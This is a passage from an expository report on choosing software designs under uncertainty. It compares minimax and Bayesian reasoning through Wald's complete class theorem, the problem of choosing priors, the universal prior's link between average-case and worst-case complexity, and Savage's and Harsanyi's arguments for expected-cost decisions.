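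The two figures meet, which proves that the algorithm is minimax and that the uniform prior is least favourable. Wald noted that this check often makes minimax solutions easy to find: look for a prior and a Bayes-optimal rule whose largest expected cost is no higher than its average under that prior. (For a string of 1,000 bits the exact value is about 3.49, because each zero found in the right half slightly improves the odds of the next look there.)

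A designer who knows where the ones tend to be can average fewer than 3.5 looks. Suppose the ones are in the left half nine times out of ten, and otherwise all valid strings are equally likely. The Bayes-optimal order is to look in the left half four times, then alternate, starting with the right. This takes about 2.1 looks on average when the ones are on the left and 7 when they are on the right, or 2.6 overall. This order beats the minimax algorithm if the ones are on the left more than about 72 per cent of the time.

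Few practical problems are as easy to solve as this puzzle. Linear programming, a standard method, can in principle find a least favourable prior for any finite problem, but it needs a variable for every possible input. There are about 10^149 valid strings of 1,000 bits, and the puzzle could be solved by hand only because it is symmetric.

### Wald's complete class theorem

The minimax theorem connects worst-case designs with least favourable priors, and Wald's *complete class theorem* links every *admissible* design, meaning one that no available design dominates, to some prior. Wald (1947) showed in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under "some weak conditions", for any rule there is one that is Bayes-optimal under some prior and does at least as well in every case.

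In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that there are finitely many inputs, that the designer can randomise, and that costs have a lower bound. It also assumes that if designs can get arbitrarily close to a combination of costs, some design achieves that combination or a better one. Under these conditions, every admissible design is Bayes-optimal under some prior.

The proof is geometric. In the first example, Design A has a loss of 10 on ordinary inputs and 1,000 on awkward ones, while Design B has a loss of 20 on both. Plot each design as a point, with its loss on ordinary inputs on the horizontal axis and its loss on awkward inputs on the vertical axis. Lotteries between A and B fill in the segment that joins them. Through any point that no other point dominates, you can draw a straight line with none of the set below it. The slope of that line gives the odds in the prior. The line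 through A and B falls by 980 for every 10 it moves across, so the odds are 98 to 1 against an awkward input, a probability of 1 in 99.

B sits at a corner of the set, where many lines touch it, so it is Bayes-optimal for every share of awkward inputs from 1 in 99, the break-even share in the original calculation, up to all of them. Each of these shares is also least favourable, because the lowest average cost is 20 throughout. Minimising the largest expected regret instead means choosing A with probability 1/99. This is Bayes-optimal only if awkward inputs make up exactly 1 in 99, since at any other share one of the two designs is strictly better.

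Wald gave a statistical example in which the implied prior is easy to calculate. A statistician must decide which of two known distributions produced a sample, and either kind of error incurs a loss of 1. Every Bayes-optimal rule accepts the second distribution if the ratio of the sample's probability under the second to its probability under the first exceeds a threshold. That threshold equals the prior odds in favour of the first distribution. A statistician who sets it at 19 to keep one kind of error rare, without considering priors, therefore makes the same decisions as one who started out 95 per cent confident in the first distribution.

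*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, an essay critical of the view that all good reasoning approximates Bayesian reasoning, calls these theorems by far the best argument a Bayesian has. It also points out that admissibility is a weak requirement. An estimator that gives the same answer whatever the data is often admissible. For example, a broken thermometer that always reads 20 degrees is unbeatable when the temperature is exactly 20, and it is Bayes-optimal for someone who was already certain of 20 degrees. A and B are both admissible too, so the theorems cannot help a designer choose between them.

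### Is a worst-case designer a Bayesian with a gloomy prior?

These results can be read as showing that worst-case designers have very pessimistic priors. LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, gives the example of a friend who offers either 1 euro in cash or a cheque for 1,000 euros that might bounce. The worst-case rule is to take the cash, but a Bayesian would do so only if the cheque had at least a 99.9 per cent chance of bouncing. LaValle concludes that worst-case analysis can be seen as a special case of probabilistic analysis that puts most of the probability on the worst outcomes, and he asks what could justify such a prior.

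The question is a good one for the cheque, but the implied prior is often much less pessimistic. B is the right choice for a Bayesian who thinks that 2 per cent of inputs are awkward. In the scanning game the least favourable prior is an even split, and in the puzzle it treats all valid strings alike, which is what many people with no information would have assumed. LaValle's *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* gives another example, in which a robot has three possible actions. The action with the best worst case has a cost of at most 1. It is also the best on average under an optimistic prior, which gives probability 4/5 to a state of the world in which the action costs −1.

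A designer does not have to believe a least favourable prior. It follows from the costs and the available designs, so changing those can change the prior even if the designer has learned nothing about the inputs. Suppose that in the scanning game, scanning from the right now costs 25 instead of 9 when the target is on the left. The minimax program then scans from the left with probability 3/4, for an expected cost of 7 on either input. It is Bayes-optimal only under a prior that puts the target on the left with probability 1/4, down from 1/2, although the targets have not moved. A designer who believed in the even split would now always scan from the left, for an average cost of 5 and a worst case of 9. Adding a design can also change the least favourable prior. If the original game gains a third scan that costs 2 for a target on the left and 5 for one on the right, the least favourable probability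 of a target on the left falls from 1/2 to 4/11.

Wald did not treat these priors as beliefs. He wrote that he discussed Bayes-optimal rules mainly because he needed them for his theorems. In his version of the game, the experimenter plays against Nature, whose best strategy is the least favourable prior. He admitted that Nature can hardly be said to want to maximise anyone's losses, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did.

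Still, the shifting prior causes a problem for anyone who applies the minimax rule to one decision at a time. Suppose two programs search for the same target, the first with the original costs and the second with the cost of 25. If each makes its own minimax choice, their combined expected cost is 5 + 7 = 12, wherever the target is. If the first program always scans from the right and the second always scans from the left, the combined cost is only 9 + 1 = 10 for a target on the left and 1 + 9 = 10 for one on the right. The complete class theorem ensures that the separate choices are dominated in this way because no single prior supports both of them. The first requires a probability of 1/2 that the target is on the left, and the second requires 1/4.

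The worst-case designer can avoid this loss without adopting a belief by applying the minimax rule to both searches as a single problem. This gives the plan that costs 10, which is Bayes-optimal for any probability from 1/4 to 1/2. A Bayesian gets the same consistency by using one prior for both searches, without having to consider them together. That is a considerable practical advantage for a designer who has many separate decisions to make about the same inputs.

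### When the equivalence fails

Both theorems depend on randomising. Suppose the original scanning game also offers a slow, thorough scan with a loss of 6 wherever the target is. If the designer must commit to one method, the minimax rule selects the thorough scan, because either quick scan can have a loss of 9. Yet no prior makes the thorough scan Bayes-optimal, since under every prior at least one quick scan has an expected loss of 5 or less. Tossing a coin to choose between the quick scans would dominate the thorough scan, with an expected loss of 5 rather than 6 on both inputs, but the designer can't randomise. The same problem arises if an opponent can see how the coin lands before placing the target, because the coin toss then has a loss of 9 and the thorough scan again has the smallest worst-case loss.

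LaValle preserves the Bayesian reading here by letting the probabilities depend on the design. If every quick scan would almost certainly meet a target at the far end, the thorough scan has the lowest average loss. But these probabilities are no longer a prior over inputs in the usual sense, because they describe a world that responds to the designer's choice. That is sometimes realistic, but it isn't what people usually mean when they say that worst-case designers have a hidden prior.

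Randomising is unnecessary in some estimation problems. If the loss is a convex function of the estimate, as squared error is, reporting the average of two estimates gives an expected loss no greater than choosing between them at random. This is one reason *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian* lists convex losses among the usual conditions for the complete class theorem. The other condition it names is a *compact* set of possibilities, which excludes, for example, an unknown quantity that could be any number.

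Without that second condition, a good design may be Bayes-optimal under no prior. Suppose an instrument takes one reading of an unknown quantity with an error variance of 1, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. Reporting the reading unchanged has an expected loss of 1, whatever the quantity is, and if the error is normally distributed, no other rule has a lower maximum expected loss. A Bayesian with a normal prior centred on zero always shrinks the reading towards zero. If the prior's variance is 100, the Bayesian reports 100/101 of the reading, and the loss averaged over the prior falls to about 0.99. This advantage approaches zero as the prior widens but never reaches it. The unchanged reading is therefore a limit of Bayes-optimal rules, or what Wald called a Bayes solution "in the wide sense". The essay makes the same point about least squares, the standard way to fit a line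 to data. A Bayesian can only approximate it with wider and wider priors, which the essay's author doubts anyone would want to hold.

In other infinite problems, the two rules disagree even in the limit. Suppose a programmer must choose the size of a buffer, the memory that holds an incoming message. The program fails, with a loss of 1, if the message is longer than the buffer. Messages can have any finite length, and using more memory adds no loss. Under any prior over lengths, a large enough buffer makes failure as unlikely as the programmer wants, so the average loss can be arbitrarily close to 0. But for any buffer size, or any lottery over sizes, some messages are long enough to make failure practically certain, so the worst-case loss cannot be less than 1. Von Neumann's equation fails here because it requires these two values to be equal. Wald extended the theorem to many infinite problems,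 including those in which a finite list of designs comes arbitrarily close to matching every other design on all inputs. No finite list of buffers does that, because a message can always be too long for the largest buffer on the list. If the programmer imposes a maximum message length, a buffer of that length never fails, and both values are 0.

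## Where could a prior over unseen inputs come from?

A Bayesian designer needs a prior that describes the inputs the system will actually receive. The least favourable prior is unsuitable because it doesn't depend on what the users are like. Philosophers call the question of how to choose a starting distribution the *problem of the priors*. Subjective Bayesians such as Savage accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability, as Lopez-Wild explains in *Testing for Priors*, so the designer only has to express what they already believe. Objective Bayesians such as the physicist E. T. Jaynes want further rules, so that the prior doesn't depend on who chooses it. Jaynes required that two problems with the same prior information get the same prior probabilities.

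### Equal probabilities depend on the description

The oldest such rule is the *principle of indifference*, which gives every case the same probability unless there is a reason to favour one. To use it, the designer must decide what the cases are. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the problem with a factory that makes cubes with sides of anything up to 1 metre. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre is 1/2. But those same cubes have faces of at most a quarter of a square metre, so if all face areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8.

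How a designer describes the inputs can change which design is best under a uniform prior. Suppose a program has to process square images up to 1,000 pixels wide. Routine R takes 1 second for images up to 500 pixels wide and 5 seconds for larger ones, while routine S always takes 3.5 seconds. If all widths are equally likely, R takes 3 seconds on average and is faster than S. If all pixel counts are equally likely, only a quarter of the images are up to 500 pixels wide, so R takes 4 seconds on average and S is faster. A designer who knows nothing about the images has no reason to prefer widths to pixel counts.

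Under Jaynes's criterion, if ignorance of the width and ignorance of the pixel count are the same state of information, the prior should give the same answer for both. Spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the width achieves this, because the logarithm of a square image's pixel count is twice the logarithm of its width. But the designer still needs a source for the range of widths, which affects the result. If widths run from 1 to 1,000 pixels, this prior gives a 90 per cent chance that the next image is at most 500 pixels wide, and if they run from 100 to 1,000 pixels, the chance is 70 per cent.

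Engineers face the same difficulty when they move between a system and its parts. Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, considers a system that fails if either of two components fails. An assessor who knows nothing might treat all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Doing this for each component gives the system an average failure probability of 3/4, while doing it for the system directly gives 1/2. After ten tests in which one component fails once, the two estimates still differ, at about 24 per cent and 17 per cent. Guarro concludes that an assessor cannot claim complete ignorance at both levels. The same arithmetic applies to a form that is awkward to process if either of two fields contains something unusual.

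Jaynes also proposed a more general rule, the *maximum entropy principle*, which lets the designer use partial knowledge. The designer writes down the known facts as constraints and, from all the distributions that satisfy them, picks the one with the largest entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{x} P(x)\log P(x),$$

which measures how evenly the probability is spread. With a finite list of cases and no constraints, this gives equal probabilities again, and so the same dependence on how the designer lists the cases.

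Adding a known fact about the inputs can still leave a prior badly wrong about the inputs that matter. Suppose a programmer knows only that messages average 100 bytes, and needs to know how often one will overflow a 1,000-byte buffer. Under the maximum entropy prior over lengths, about 1 message in 21,000 does. But the average is also 100 bytes if 99 per cent of messages are 50 bytes long and 1 per cent are 5,050 bytes long, and then 1 message in 100 overflows the buffer, more than 200 times as many. The average does not determine how common very long messages are.

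### Bits as fair coin flips

Since computers store every input as bits, a prior could give equal probability to every string of a given length. This assumes that each bit is an independent fair coin flip, which is a very strong claim about the inputs, even though the prior may look like the natural way to express ignorance. Under this prior, the probability that 1,000 given bits are all zeros is 2^−1000, or about 10^−301. A one-megabyte file has about 8 million places where a run of 1,000 zeros could begin, so the chance that it contains one is less than 10^−294. Yet real files often contain runs of zeros longer than 1,000 bits (125 bytes), for example as padding or in the black areas of an uncompressed image.

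The success of file compression is further evidence against the coin-flip prior. No lossless method can shorten more than about 1 in 500 strings of a given length by 10 bits or more, because there are too few strings that short. If real files were like coin flips, compression programs would be almost useless. The prior also prevents learning, because a designer who held it would still give the next bit an even chance of being a one after seeing a million zeros.

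An average over all strings can also hide errors on the inputs that people use most. In *The Power of Noise*, Steinhardt (2014) imagines an addition program that is always right except that it returns 3 for 1 + 1. Nobody would accept this program, even though it fails only about once in 18 billion billion uses if all pairs of 32-bit numbers are equally likely.

### Similar systems and expert judgement

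Records from similar systems are usually better evidence than a formal rule, but the designer has to decide which systems count as similar. Statisticians call the chosen group a *reference class*. For example, a designer might be choosing between the earlier designs A (10 on ordinary inputs, 1,000 on awkward ones) and B (always 20) for a system that will book hospital appointments. If 0.4 per cent of inputs were awkward in other hospital software but 3 per cent were in other booking software, A would average 13.96 by the hospital records and 39.70 by the booking records, so the choice of class determines which design has the lower average. Narrower classes resemble the new system more closely but contain fewer records, and there are no records for a class containing only the new system.

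Good records at one level of description may be little help at another. Guarro thinks it is easy to defend a range of 1 to 10 per cent for the chance that a typical large launch vehicle certified by the US government fails on a mission, but much harder to give a range for a check valve or a circuit board inside it. For nuclear plants, by contrast, most of the data are about components. Similarly, a hospital may know how many appointments it makes each week without knowing how often its staff type a name that a new program cannot handle.

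If there are no suitable records, the designer can ask people who know the work. Strigini and Littlewood warn that forecasts of use are often wrong, and experiments on judgement give another reason for caution. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the true values of unfamiliar quantities. The true values should have fallen outside these ranges about 2 per cent of the time, but they did so roughly 40 per cent of the time, and still about 20 per cent after the students had practised with feedback. Weather forecasters do much better with the chance of rain, but they make the same kind of forecast every day and soon find out whether they were right. Someone forecasting the inputs of a new system rarely has that kind of practice.

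The students estimated general facts, not software use, so the exact error rates may not carry over. But overconfidence on that scale would be enough to change the choice of design. Suppose an expert gives a 98 per cent chance that 1 in 200 inputs will be awkward and a 2 per cent chance that 1 in 20 will be. A then averages 15.84 and beats B. If such an expert is wrong a fifth of the time, rather than 2 per cent of the time, A averages 23.86 and B is better.

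A more basic problem is that nobody has precise beliefs about most inputs. A program with 100 yes-or-no settings has about 10^30 possible inputs, and a full prior needs a probability for each. Lopez-Wild notes that statisticians working with very large sets of possibilities usually choose priors partly for convenience, so the prior represents only some of what they believe. He sympathizes with the subjective view but thinks it gives no guidance to people who are unsure how to express their beliefs as a prior.

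Lopez-Wild proposes starting with sequences that would surprise you. Someone testing a strange coin may be unable to state a prior but may still know that a long run of heads would be surprising. The person writes a procedure that lists successive sets of sequences, each set inside the one before and more surprising. A prior is *compatible* with the list if it gives the nth set a probability of at most 2^−n. Lopez-Wild proves that at least one computable prior is always compatible. The person must then choose one of the compatible priors.

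For a designer, that last step may contain the whole difficulty. Suppose the nth set contains every log that starts with n awkward inputs in a row. If inputs are awkward independently with probability p, every value of p up to one half is compatible, including values that favour A and values that favour B. Lopez-Wild argues that compatible priors are about equally good in the long run, but that is no help before the first input arrives. (The designer could also keep the whole set of priors, which calls for a different decision rule.)

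### A prior that favours simple inputs

Real inputs tend to have patterns because people and programs produce them. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general prior that gives more probability to simple strings. Its measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string x. The programming language must be one in which no complete program is the beginning of another. The *universal prior* is then

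$$m(x) = 2^{-K(x)}.$$

The universal prior can also be defined, up to a constant factor, by flipping a fair coin for each bit of a program, running the program, and taking its output as the input. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) calls this equivalence somewhat surprising. The coin-flip prior, by contrast, uses the flips directly as the input. A short program is much more likely to come up by chance than a long one, so strings with short programs get most of the probability.

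A one followed by n zeros has a short program, because the program only needs to specify n. Li and Vitanyi (1992) show in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* that the string's probability under the universal distribution is at least of order 1/(n(log n)²). For 1,000 zeros, that is about 1 in 100,000, apart from a constant factor that depends on the programming language. Fair coin flips would produce the same string with probability about 10^−301.

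The universal prior also comes close to covering every distribution that a program could describe. If a program can approximate the probabilities P(x) from below, then

$$c_P\, m(x) \ge P(x) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

where c_P is about 2 to the power of the length of the shortest program for P, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* states. So the universal prior never gives an input less than a fixed fraction of its probability under P. Because of this property, *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes it as "accounting for maximal ignorance".

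### Short programs have simple worst inputs

In the comments on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Peter de Blanc pointed out that Quicksort's worst input is simple, because "the worst input for this sorting program" is a short description however long the list is. Wei Dai extended the point to any short program that makes no random choices. Its worst input must also be simple, so a Bayesian with a simplicity prior must give it a probability too large to ignore.

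The argument uses a program that finds the worst input. The program contains the M bits of the design's code, the input length n, and fixed instructions to run the design on every input of that length and output the one on which it runs slowest. Specifying n takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, or about 29 bits when n is one million. The worst input of that length therefore has complexity at most about M + 29 bits, plus a constant for the instructions. The coin-flip prior would give it probability 2^−1,000,000.

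Dai saw three options for the designer: add randomness, find a design without a bad worst case, or show that preventing the worst case would use more resources than it saves. He thought adding randomness usually took so few resources that the others were not worth the trouble. De Blanc suggested doing this by shuffling the list with a long string of random bits, so that any description of the worst input would have to describe those bits too. This is consistent with the proof that, under a known prior, some fixed algorithm always does at least as well as a randomised one, because a fixed algorithm can store a long random string, though it is then no longer a short program.

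Another commenter objected that random number generators often start from only 16 to 32 random bits, which adds almost no complexity. That is correct by the standards of the theory, but in practice 32 extra bits can make the worst input about 4 billion times less likely.

Steinhardt credits de Blanc and Dai with a version of the argument about wrong answers. Let L be the length of some program that always solves a problem correctly, and M the length of a program that may make mistakes. If the two ever disagree, a program containing both can try inputs one by one until it finds one where they disagree, and output it. This program's length is about L + M, so the universal prior gives that input a probability of at least about 2^−(L+M). Therefore, if the second program's chance of error under the universal prior is well below 2^−(L+M), it can never be wrong.

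Steinhardt concludes that, under this prior, being right "almost always" is roughly the same as being right always. A Bayesian who adopts it still faces the question of whether P equals BPP. But the two standards coincide only at extremely small error rates. If each program is 500 bits long, the threshold is about 10^−301, so an error rate of one in a billion would be far too high to rule out mistakes.

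### Average cost under the universal prior

Li and Vitanyi proved more generally that, for any algorithm that finishes on every input, the average running time under the universal prior equals the worst-case running time up to a constant factor. The same holds for memory. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, credit Leonid Levin with the first proof that a distribution with this property exists.

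The proof is short. Let t(x) be the algorithm's time on input x, T(n) its longest time on any input of n bits, and w the first input of that length, in dictionary order, that takes this long. Let a be the total probability that m gives to inputs of n bits. Now define a new distribution P that moves all of a onto w, and do the same for every other length. A program can approximate P from below, because it can find w by running the algorithm on every input of that length. By the covering property, c_P m(w) is at least a, and so

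$$\frac{1}{a}\sum_{x} m(x)\,t(x) \;\ge\; \frac{m(w)}{a}\,T(n) \;\ge\; \frac{T(n)}{c_P},$$

where the sum is over inputs of n bits. Among inputs of any given length, the slowest has a probability of at least 1/c_P, and c_P does not depend on the length.

If all orders of a list of n items are equally likely, Quicksort's average time grows in proportion to n log n, but under the universal prior it grows in proportion to n². The lists that slow it down, such as those already in order, are rare but simple to describe, so the universal prior gives them more probability.

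So using a prior can lead to the same choices as worst-case design. Suppose one design's worst-case time grows faster than another's. For long enough inputs, its worst-case time divided by its constant will exceed the other design's worst-case time, so its average time under the universal prior will also be higher. A Bayesian who uses this prior will therefore compare designs by how fast their worst cases grow, as a worst-case designer would. The Bayesian does this because bad worst cases are likely enough under the prior to matter.

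### How far the result reaches

The constant c_P limits how useful the theorem is for inputs of ordinary size. It grows exponentially with the length of the program for P, which normally includes the algorithm's code. If that program has 1,000 bits, c_P is about 10^301. Quicksort's worst case on 1,000 items is about 500,000 comparisons, so the theorem guarantees only that its average is at least 500,000 divided by 10^301. The same constant matters less for an algorithm whose worst-case time on n-bit inputs is 2^n steps. On inputs of 1,100 bits, its average must be at least 2^100 steps, which is already too many to run.

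The guarantee may be far too weak for an input that is simple in its own right. An ordered list can be described without Quicksort's code. For 1,000 items, ordered lists would account for half of Quicksort's average running time if about 1 in 46 lists were ordered. For a million items, 1 in 20,000 would be enough. Those shares are plausible for real data, and a programmer can judge them without calculating a universal prior.

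Other worst inputs have short descriptions that nobody could follow in practice. Finding "the slowest input of 1,000 bits" by trying them all would mean running the design 2^1000 times. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes a bound on running time by Antunes and Fortnow. It applies to yes-or-no problems that algorithms can solve quickly on average for every distribution that an efficient program can generate. The time needed on any input is at most exponential in the gap between the length of its shortest *fast* program and the length of its shortest program of any kind, with a small allowance for the input's length. An input can therefore be very slow only if its short description takes very long to run. An ordered list has a short, fast program, so ordinary processes often produce one. The argument about simple worst inputs is a serious warning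 about inputs like ordered lists, but a much weaker one about inputs that only an enormous search could find.

Bogdanov and Trevisan mention an argument that every distribution found in nature can be generated by an efficient program. Nobody has proved an equivalence like Li and Vitanyi's for distributions of this kind. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a large family of problems that includes every yes-or-no question whose "yes" answers are easy to check. It is still unknown whether these problems must all be easy in the worst case if they are all easy on average under every such distribution. The best known result, which Hirahara proved in 2021, is that they could then all be solved in worst-case time 2^(O(n/log n)), which is only slightly better than exponential.

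Li and Vitanyi thought their theorem had practical importance because real inputs often come from simple computable processes, and the universal prior is then a good estimate of the true probabilities. But the estimate can be too high for any particular input. If another program shuffles every list before Quicksort receives it, ordered lists will almost never arrive, though the universal prior still gives them a substantial probability. This can happen because the covering property only ensures that the prior doesn't give too little probability to inputs that occur.

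The universal prior also cannot be computed. No program can find K(x) for every string x, because a shorter program that is still running might eventually output x. The prior depends on the programming language too. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares a string of zeros with a string of ten zeros followed by ones. The all-zero string has the shorter program in Python, but the other string does in a suitably contrived language. If a translator between two languages takes 1,000 bits, their priors can differ by a factor of about 10^301 on a single string, which is as large as the gap between a likely input and 1,000 zeros from a fair coin. The designer therefore has to choose a language instead of choosing between widths and pixel counts.

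Defenders of the universal prior reply that its different versions converge as data accumulate, and that programs can approximate it. Neth argues that they cannot rely on both replies, because the computable approximations do not always converge. Convergence is of little use for an unbuilt system anyway, because the designer has to choose before there are any data.

### No data to correct the prior, and inputs that respond

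In most statistical work, a poor prior does limited damage because the data soon outweigh it. Suppose one designer treats every share of awkward inputs from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the expected share is 50 per cent. Another uses a prior equivalent to 200 past inputs, one of them awkward, so the expected share is 0.5 per cent. Before the system runs, the first designer chooses B and the second chooses A. After 1,000 inputs, 5 of them awkward, their estimates are 0.6 per cent and 0.5 per cent, and both would choose A. But they made their choices before seeing these inputs, and changing the system afterwards may be expensive.

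A log of A's inputs wouldn't show how B would have done either, because people may send different inputs to different designs, a possibility that LaValle's P(x | d) allows for. So the company can learn that A costs more than expected without learning whether B would have cost less.

People's response to a design can lower or raise its average cost. Suppose 2 per cent of today's jobs are awkward, which gives A an average cost of 29.80. If users notice that A is slow on large files and start splitting them, the share may fall to 0.5 per cent. A's average cost would then be 14.95, although this figure leaves out the users' extra work. If instead somebody learns which files slow A down and deliberately sends enough of them to make up a tenth of all jobs, the average rises to 109. A prior based on today's jobs would be wrong in both cases, even if it described those jobs perfectly.

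Publishing a program can also make its worst inputs easier to produce. Before A exists, a description of its worst input generally has to include A's code, unless the input is simple for some other reason. Once people have copies of A, they can work from those, and the description no longer needs to include the code. In one comment on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, the adversary is a person who knows which open-source program you use. That person can study how a fixed sorting routine picks items and build a list that makes it slow. To include this in the prior, the designer would have to predict, before writing the routine, who will read the code and what they will want to do with it.

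## Why do Bayesians say to use a prior anyway?

Bayesians' main argument for using a prior, even when one is hard to find, is a theorem from Savage's 1954 book. Savage proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in a certain sense acts as if they had a prior, even if they have never thought of one. So a designer who refuses to state a prior either has one implicitly or makes choices that conflict with one another.

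### What Savage proved

Savage described a decision in terms of states, acts and consequences. A state fully describes whatever the person is uncertain about, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg straight into the bowl, which ruins the omelette if the egg is bad, or break it into a saucer first, which leaves a saucer to wash. For a designer, the acts are the designs, the states are the inputs, and the consequence is how well the design performs on the input.

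Savage's theorem rests on seven axioms about which acts a person prefers. The first is that the person can compare any two acts, and that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The second is that when comparing two acts, the person ignores the states in which both have the same consequences.

The second axiom comes from what Savage called the *sure-thing principle*. A businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy it without waiting to find out. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) points out that Savage used the principle only informally, to motivate his second and third axioms.

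Under the third axiom, the person's ranking of consequences doesn't depend on the state. This seems to fail for someone who prefers a bathing suit to a tennis racket if an upcoming picnic is near water, but prefers the racket if it isn't. Savage replied that the real consequences are experiences like a swim with friends, rather than possessions like a bathing suit. Similarly, if a delay matters more for urgent inputs, a designer has to assign it a larger loss for those inputs.

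Suppose someone would rather win a dollar if the brown egg is good than if the white egg is good. Savage inferred that this person thinks the brown egg is more likely to be good. Under the fourth axiom, changing the prize would not change which egg they prefer to bet on. The remaining axioms rule out a person who is indifferent to everything and cover technical matters, such as whether the states can be divided finely enough.

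These bets rank events by probability, and fine divisions turn the ranking into numbers. Suppose a designer who thinks a coin is fair would rather bet on an awkward input than on six heads in a row, but would rather bet on five heads in a row than on an awkward input. The designer's probability for an awkward input is then between 1/64 and 1/32, and longer runs of tosses can narrow the range. Similar comparisons between consequences and lotteries give each consequence a *utility*, a number for how much the person wants it. The theorem states that there is a single probability distribution P, and a utility function u, such that the person prefers act f to act g exactly when

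$$E_P[u(f)] > E_P[u(g)],$$

where E_P is the average under P. If cost is the negative of utility, this is the average-cost rule.

Savage derived both probability and utility from preferences. Other arguments for using probabilities start from stronger assumptions. According to *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, one well-known theorem assumes that the plausibility of a statement is a real number. Arguments about bets that are certain to lose money usually assume some form of expected-utility reasoning.

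The minimax rule violates the second axiom. Suppose design A has a loss of 5 on the first input, design B has a loss of 10, and both have a loss of 30 on the second. A is better because the designs differ only on the first input, where A has the smaller loss. But the minimax rule ranks them equally, because both have a worst-case loss of 30. If both losses on the second input were 0, the rule would rank A higher.

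### What the theorem leaves open

Savage's theorem does not determine which prior a person should have. In the report's first example, a designer who thinks 0.5 per cent of inputs are awkward chooses A, and one who thinks 2 per cent are awkward chooses B. Both can satisfy all the axioms, so the theorem supports neither estimate. (The complete class theorem has the same limitation.)

Savage compared his theory to logic, which can show that someone's beliefs conflict but not which belief to give up. Suppose somebody thinks that all 32 sequences of five coin tosses are equally likely, but also that getting four or five heads is more likely than getting heads on the first two tosses. If the sequences are equally likely, the first event has probability 6/32 and the second 8/32, so the two beliefs conflict, and the person could drop either one.

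Consistent beliefs can also be wrong. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, gives the example of a roulette player who feels lucky. Her bets may satisfy Savage's axioms even if her probabilities differ from the wheel's true chances. *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian* adds that every Bayesian, however mistaken, expects their own forecasts to be well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70 per cent chance will happen about 70 per cent of the time. A designer therefore can't detect a poor prior by checking only for consistency.

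P may not describe what the person believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* says that someone's preferences could satisfy the axioms while having little to do with their beliefs, though it describes belief as the best explanation of such preferences.

The economist John Harsanyi used a pair of bets to argue that people can't avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between receiving $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and receiving $100 if the candidate loses. Refusing both would be foolish, because they are free. If you choose the first, you act as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning, and if you choose the second, you act as if the chance is at most even. Similarly, a designer who chooses A acts as if awkward inputs are rarer than 1 in 99.

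### The case against worst-case rules

Harsanyi's best-known objection to worst-case rules appears in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975). The paper criticises the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people choosing the principles of a just society would use the maximin rule if they didn't know their own place in it. Harsanyi imagines someone in New York who is offered a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there the next day, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death and the worst outcome of choosing New York is a poor job, so someone following the maximin rule would stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi thought that anyone who lived by this rule could never cross a street.

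A Bayesian would weigh the two losses. If dying is a million times as bad as missing the Chicago job, the flight is worthwhile as long as the chance of a crash is below one in a million. Like LaValle, Harsanyi thought that a worst-case chooser implicitly has a prior that gives the worst outcome a probability of one or nearly one. A single refusal doesn't imply this, since any probability above one in a million would justify refusing this flight. But a worst-case chooser would still refuse if missing the job were half as bad as dying, and a Bayesian would do that only if the chance of a crash were above one half. Only a probability close to one could justify every refusal that the worst-case rule requires.

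The maximin rule's choice in this example also depends on which dangers the chooser lists. Harsanyi assumed that the person has no chance of dying soon if they stay in New York. If the list includes a fatal traffic accident there, both jobs have the same worst outcome and the rule no longer favours either, even if the accident is so unlikely that it hardly changes the average outcome.

A less dramatic case comes from statistics. Suppose a log of 10,000 independent inputs contains 100 awkward ones. The obvious estimate of the share is 1 per cent. If the loss is the squared error, the minimax estimate is

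$$\frac{100 + 50}{10{,}000 + 100} \approx 1.49\%,$$

as if the log contained another 100 inputs, half of them awkward. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the minimax method is about 0.495 percentage points, whatever the true share. The obvious method's is at most 0.5 points, when the share is one half, and only about 0.1 points when the share is 1 per cent. A minimax statistician therefore accepts errors five times as large at 1 per cent to reduce the largest typical error by about 1 per cent. Savage discussed an example of this kind and noted that people would prefer the minimax method only if they were confident that the true value was close to one half.

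Minimax regret has a different problem, which the statistician Herman Chernoff identified. Adding a design that nobody chooses can reverse the choice between two others. Suppose designs F, G and H have these losses.

| | First input | Second input | Largest regret without H | Largest regret with H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| G | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| H | 20 | 0 | not available | 20 |

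When only F and G are available, the lowest possible cost on the second input is 4. F's largest regret is then 6 and G's is 8, so the rule selects F. Adding H reduces the lowest cost on that input to 0, which raises F's largest regret to 10, and the rule now selects G. A Bayesian prefers F to G whenever the second input has a probability below 4/7, whether or not H is available. Randomising reduces the effect but does not remove it. Adding H lowers the probability of choosing F from 4/7 to 2/7, although the designer never chooses H.

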